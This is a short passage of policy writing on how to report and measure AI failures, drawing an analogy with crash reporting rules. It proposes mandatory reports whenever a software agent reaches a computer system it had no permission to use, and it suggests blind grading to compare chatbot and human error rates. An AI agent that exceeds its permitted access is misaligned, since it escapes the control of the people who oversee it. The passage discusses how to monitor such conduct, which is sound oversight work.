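The order also defines a crash in a way that leaves little to the company's judgement. For software agents, a regulator could similarly require a report whenever an agent reaches a computer system it had no permission to use, whether or not it did any damage. Companies could count such events from their logs, but only if they monitored all of the agents' activity. It would be much harder to write a definition like this for a wrong answer.

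Chatbot comparisons also lack a record of human errors like the police record of crashes. An airline may know that its chatbot gives the wrong refund rule in 2% of conversations without knowing how often its call center staff do the same. Comparing complaints would have the same problem as comparing reports of minor collisions, because customers may be more or less likely to complain about a machine than about a person. The airline could instead have reviewers grade a random sample of conversations from each, using transcripts that don't show whether a person or a chatbot gave the answer.
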